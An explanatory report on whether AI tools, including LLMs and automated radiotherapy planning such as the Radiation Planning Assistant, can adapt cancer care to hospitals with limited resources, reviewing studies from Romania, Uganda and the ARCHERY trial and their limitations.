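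In the Tuzla breast cancer study, the sample question that Umihanic and colleagues gave to GPT-4 described a 45-year-old woman with a tumour between 2 and 5 cm across and no known spread to her lymph nodes. The tumour had hormone receptors and high levels of HER2, so both hormone therapy and trastuzumab, a drug that targets HER2, should help her. The question did not state which drugs or machines the hospital had. The table illustrates how her plan might change, though it does not reproduce any one guideline.

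| What the hospital lacks | How the plan might change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Chemotherapy with trastuzumab, then a lumpectomy and radiotherapy, more trastuzumab to complete a year, and hormone therapy for at least five years |
| Trastuzumab | Chemotherapy, surgery and hormone therapy go ahead, but with a higher risk that the cancer will return |
| A radiotherapy machine | A mastectomy replaces the lumpectomy, because a lumpectomy without radiotherapy would leave a higher risk of recurrence in the breast |
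| A HER2 test | The hospital sends tissue to another laboratory and avoids delaying surgery for long while it waits |
| Trastuzumab and a radiotherapy machine | Mastectomy, chemotherapy and tamoxifen |

A good tool would check whether the patient could travel to a hospital with the missing drug or machine before changing her plan. It would also name the treatment she was missing, so that her doctor did not mistake the reduced plan for the best one. A hospital could list what it can provide once and include that list with every question to the tool. The Kenyan clinics did something similar when they stopped their tool from recommending tests they could not do.

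These guidelines are relevant to rich countries too. *Early Detection for Colorectal Cancer*, an ASCO guideline, notes that resources differ within countries, for example between rural and urban areas. A rural American hospital may have access to every drug but no radiotherapy machine within 100 miles, so a single resource level would not describe it well.

Some hospitals fall below Basic, the lowest level of the NCCN framework. *Geospatial analysis and impact of targeted development of breast cancer care* used the framework to classify hospitals in The Gambia and had to add three levels beneath Basic. Hospitals at the lowest of these could screen for breast cancer and examine patients but could not confirm a diagnosis in the laboratory.

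An AI tool could bring these guidelines to doctors who have never heard of them. In the Nigerian survey of 277 health professionals, those who attended tumour boards more often were more likely to know about the Harmonized Guidelines, and only 38% attended boards routinely (*Health Care Professional Adherence to Breast Cancer Management Guidelines in Nigeria*). Doctors with the least contact with specialists may therefore learn the most from such a tool.

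Retrieval can supply only answers that experts have agreed on. According to *Global consensus for the screening, diagnosis, staging, treatment, and surveillance*, an international panel considered 72 questions about treating ovarian cancer with very limited resources, and reached consensus on ten and a simple majority on another 26. On the other 36, an LLM would have no agreed answer to retrieve and might respond with too much confidence.

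No published study appears to have tested whether LLMs follow resource-stratified guidelines. The Romanian study came fairly close, because its case summaries included a field for local access to treatment and insurance cover. Four LLMs recommended treatments for the 27 patients. Two specialists then rated these recommendations and the treatments the patients had received, without knowing which was which. The first specialist gave the real treatments an average of 4.52 out of five, and the LLMs' recommendations averages between 4.37 and 4.48. The LLMs averaged 4.54 when molecular results were available and 4.34 when they were not.

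However, Popescu and colleagues asked the specialists to judge the plans by standard NCCN and European guidelines, so an LLM could have scored well with a plan that the hospital could not carry out. The first specialist was also married to one of the researchers. The second found no significant difference between the LLMs' plans and the real treatments either, but a study of 27 patients could have detected only a large difference.

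A more direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could give an LLM the Tuzla woman's case several times, changing only what the hospital can provide, and check whether the plan changes as the matching guideline does. Unlike a counterfactual audit of race, this test would count an unchanged answer as a failure whenever the original plan had become impossible.

### AI that saves specialists' time

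The strongest counterargument is that AI can take over some of the work that causes the shortage, as well as give advice. The best-tested example in cancer care is radiotherapy planning.

Before radiotherapy, an oncologist outlines the tumour, the areas where it may have spread and the healthy organs nearby on a CT scan. This can take two to three hours. A physicist or another planner then sets the position, size and shape of the radiation beams, which can take another half day. *ARCHERY* (Aggarwal, Court and colleagues, 2023) reports that preparation can take up to 12 weeks in low- and middle-income countries because of high demand and staff shortages.

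The Radiation Planning Assistant, developed at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, automates most of both jobs. A clinic uploads the scan to a website and downloads the outlines and a plan. The tool can cut planning to just over an hour, according to ecancer's *AI tool for radiotherapy can support the global effort* (2026). *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* notes that clinics have used it for more than a year.

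In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning*, Court, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) asked 31 radiation oncologists in six countries whether they would use the AI's contours and treatment plans. At least three of the oncologists reviewed each case.

| What the tool produced | Usable as it was | Usable as it was or after minor edits |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer: plan for a rotating beam | 99% | 100% |
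| Cervical cancer: outline of the main target | 33% | 75% |
| Head and neck cancer: plan for a rotating beam | 87% | 96% |
| Head and neck cancer: outlines of the targets | 40% | 93% |
| Breast cancer after mastectomy: plan | 44% | 91% |

The tool was better at planning the beams than at outlining the areas to treat. In ordinary use, a doctor corrects the outlines before the tool plans a rotating beam, so a high score for the plan still depends on the doctor. For head and neck cancer, one oncologist accepted only 12% of the tool's lymph node outlines, while three others accepted between 72% and 100%, depending on the nodes.

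ARCHERY then tested the tool on more than 1,000 current patients at public hospitals in India, Jordan, Malaysia and South Africa. The hospitals treated each patient using a plan made in the usual way. The Radiation Planning Assistant made a second plan from the same scan, and experienced radiation oncologists elsewhere checked its outlines against international standards. King's College London reports that the assistant's plans were acceptable in more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cancer cases. The results for head and neck cancer were due later in 2026.

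The cervical cancer result is impressive, especially because low- and middle-income countries account for 94% of deaths from the disease. The prostate result is less clear. King's College London describes 85% as good enough for routine use, but Aggarwal and colleagues had aimed for 95% and wrote beforehand that doctors would probably not accept a rate such as 80%. With about 330 prostate patients, as the protocol planned, the true rate would probably lie between 81% and 89%. At 85%, about one plan in seven would need major changes, and someone has to identify those plans.

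That is harder in a clinic with few specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Global Radiotherapy Gap*, Mejia, Jacomina and colleagues (2026) discuss a newer test of the tool in which specialists in gynaecological and urological cancers found and corrected the errors, and warn that a generalist might miss some of them. Treatment advice poses the same problem, but here the doctor at least has an image to check, and the tool runs some checks of its own.

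ARCHERY could not show whether the tool lets a hospital treat more people, because no patient received an AI plan. It also required modern beam-shaping technology and excluded clinics that had only cobalt machines, an older type of radiotherapy equipment. The poorest clinics may therefore be unable to use the plans it tested, although the tool can also produce simpler ones.

Automation has saved the Uganda Cancer Institute many hours of work but may do little to shorten its queue. *Feasibility and impact of knowledge-based automated radiotherapy treatment planning* (Kavuma, Kibudde and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's radiotherapy centre has three treatment machines, three radiation oncologists, six medical physicists and nine radiation therapists for about 2,700 new patients a year. In June 2022 the centre began using different software that outlines organs automatically. This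 cut the outlining time for each patient from about 60 minutes to two and saved about 1,500 hours of work a year, which is close to one full-time job and a large gain for such a small team.

Patients still faced long waits after the institute introduced a more complex form of radiotherapy in August 2023. Kavuma and colleagues then tested automated beam planning on 60 past cases. Automated planning took 29.5 minutes on average, compared with 43.2 by hand, and the plans scored about the same for quality. *Bridging Access Gaps in Radiotherapy* reports a similar result from another clinic with few resources, but neither result shows that waits became shorter.

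A shortage of machines may be part of the reason. If all 2,700 patients had radiotherapy and needed 20 sessions on average, each of the three machines would have to deliver 72 sessions a day, 250 days a year. At ten minutes a session, each machine would have to run for 12 hours a day without a breakdown. Nine radiation therapists would struggle to staff those hours, even if every treatment plan were ready from the start.

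A clinic can treat only as many patients as its slowest step allows. If it can plan treatment for eight patients a week and has machine time for ten, doubling its planning capacity to 16 lets it treat only two more. Faster planning would add no patients if the clinic could already plan for ten. Automated planning helps most in clinics that have working machines but too few planners.

Automation can also replace only some of the missing staff. Aggarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that the world will need another 30,000 radiation oncologists, 22,000 medical physicists and 80,000 treatment radiographers by 2035. Planning software could reduce the need for the first two groups, but radiographers, who position patients and run the machines, make up about 60% of the total.
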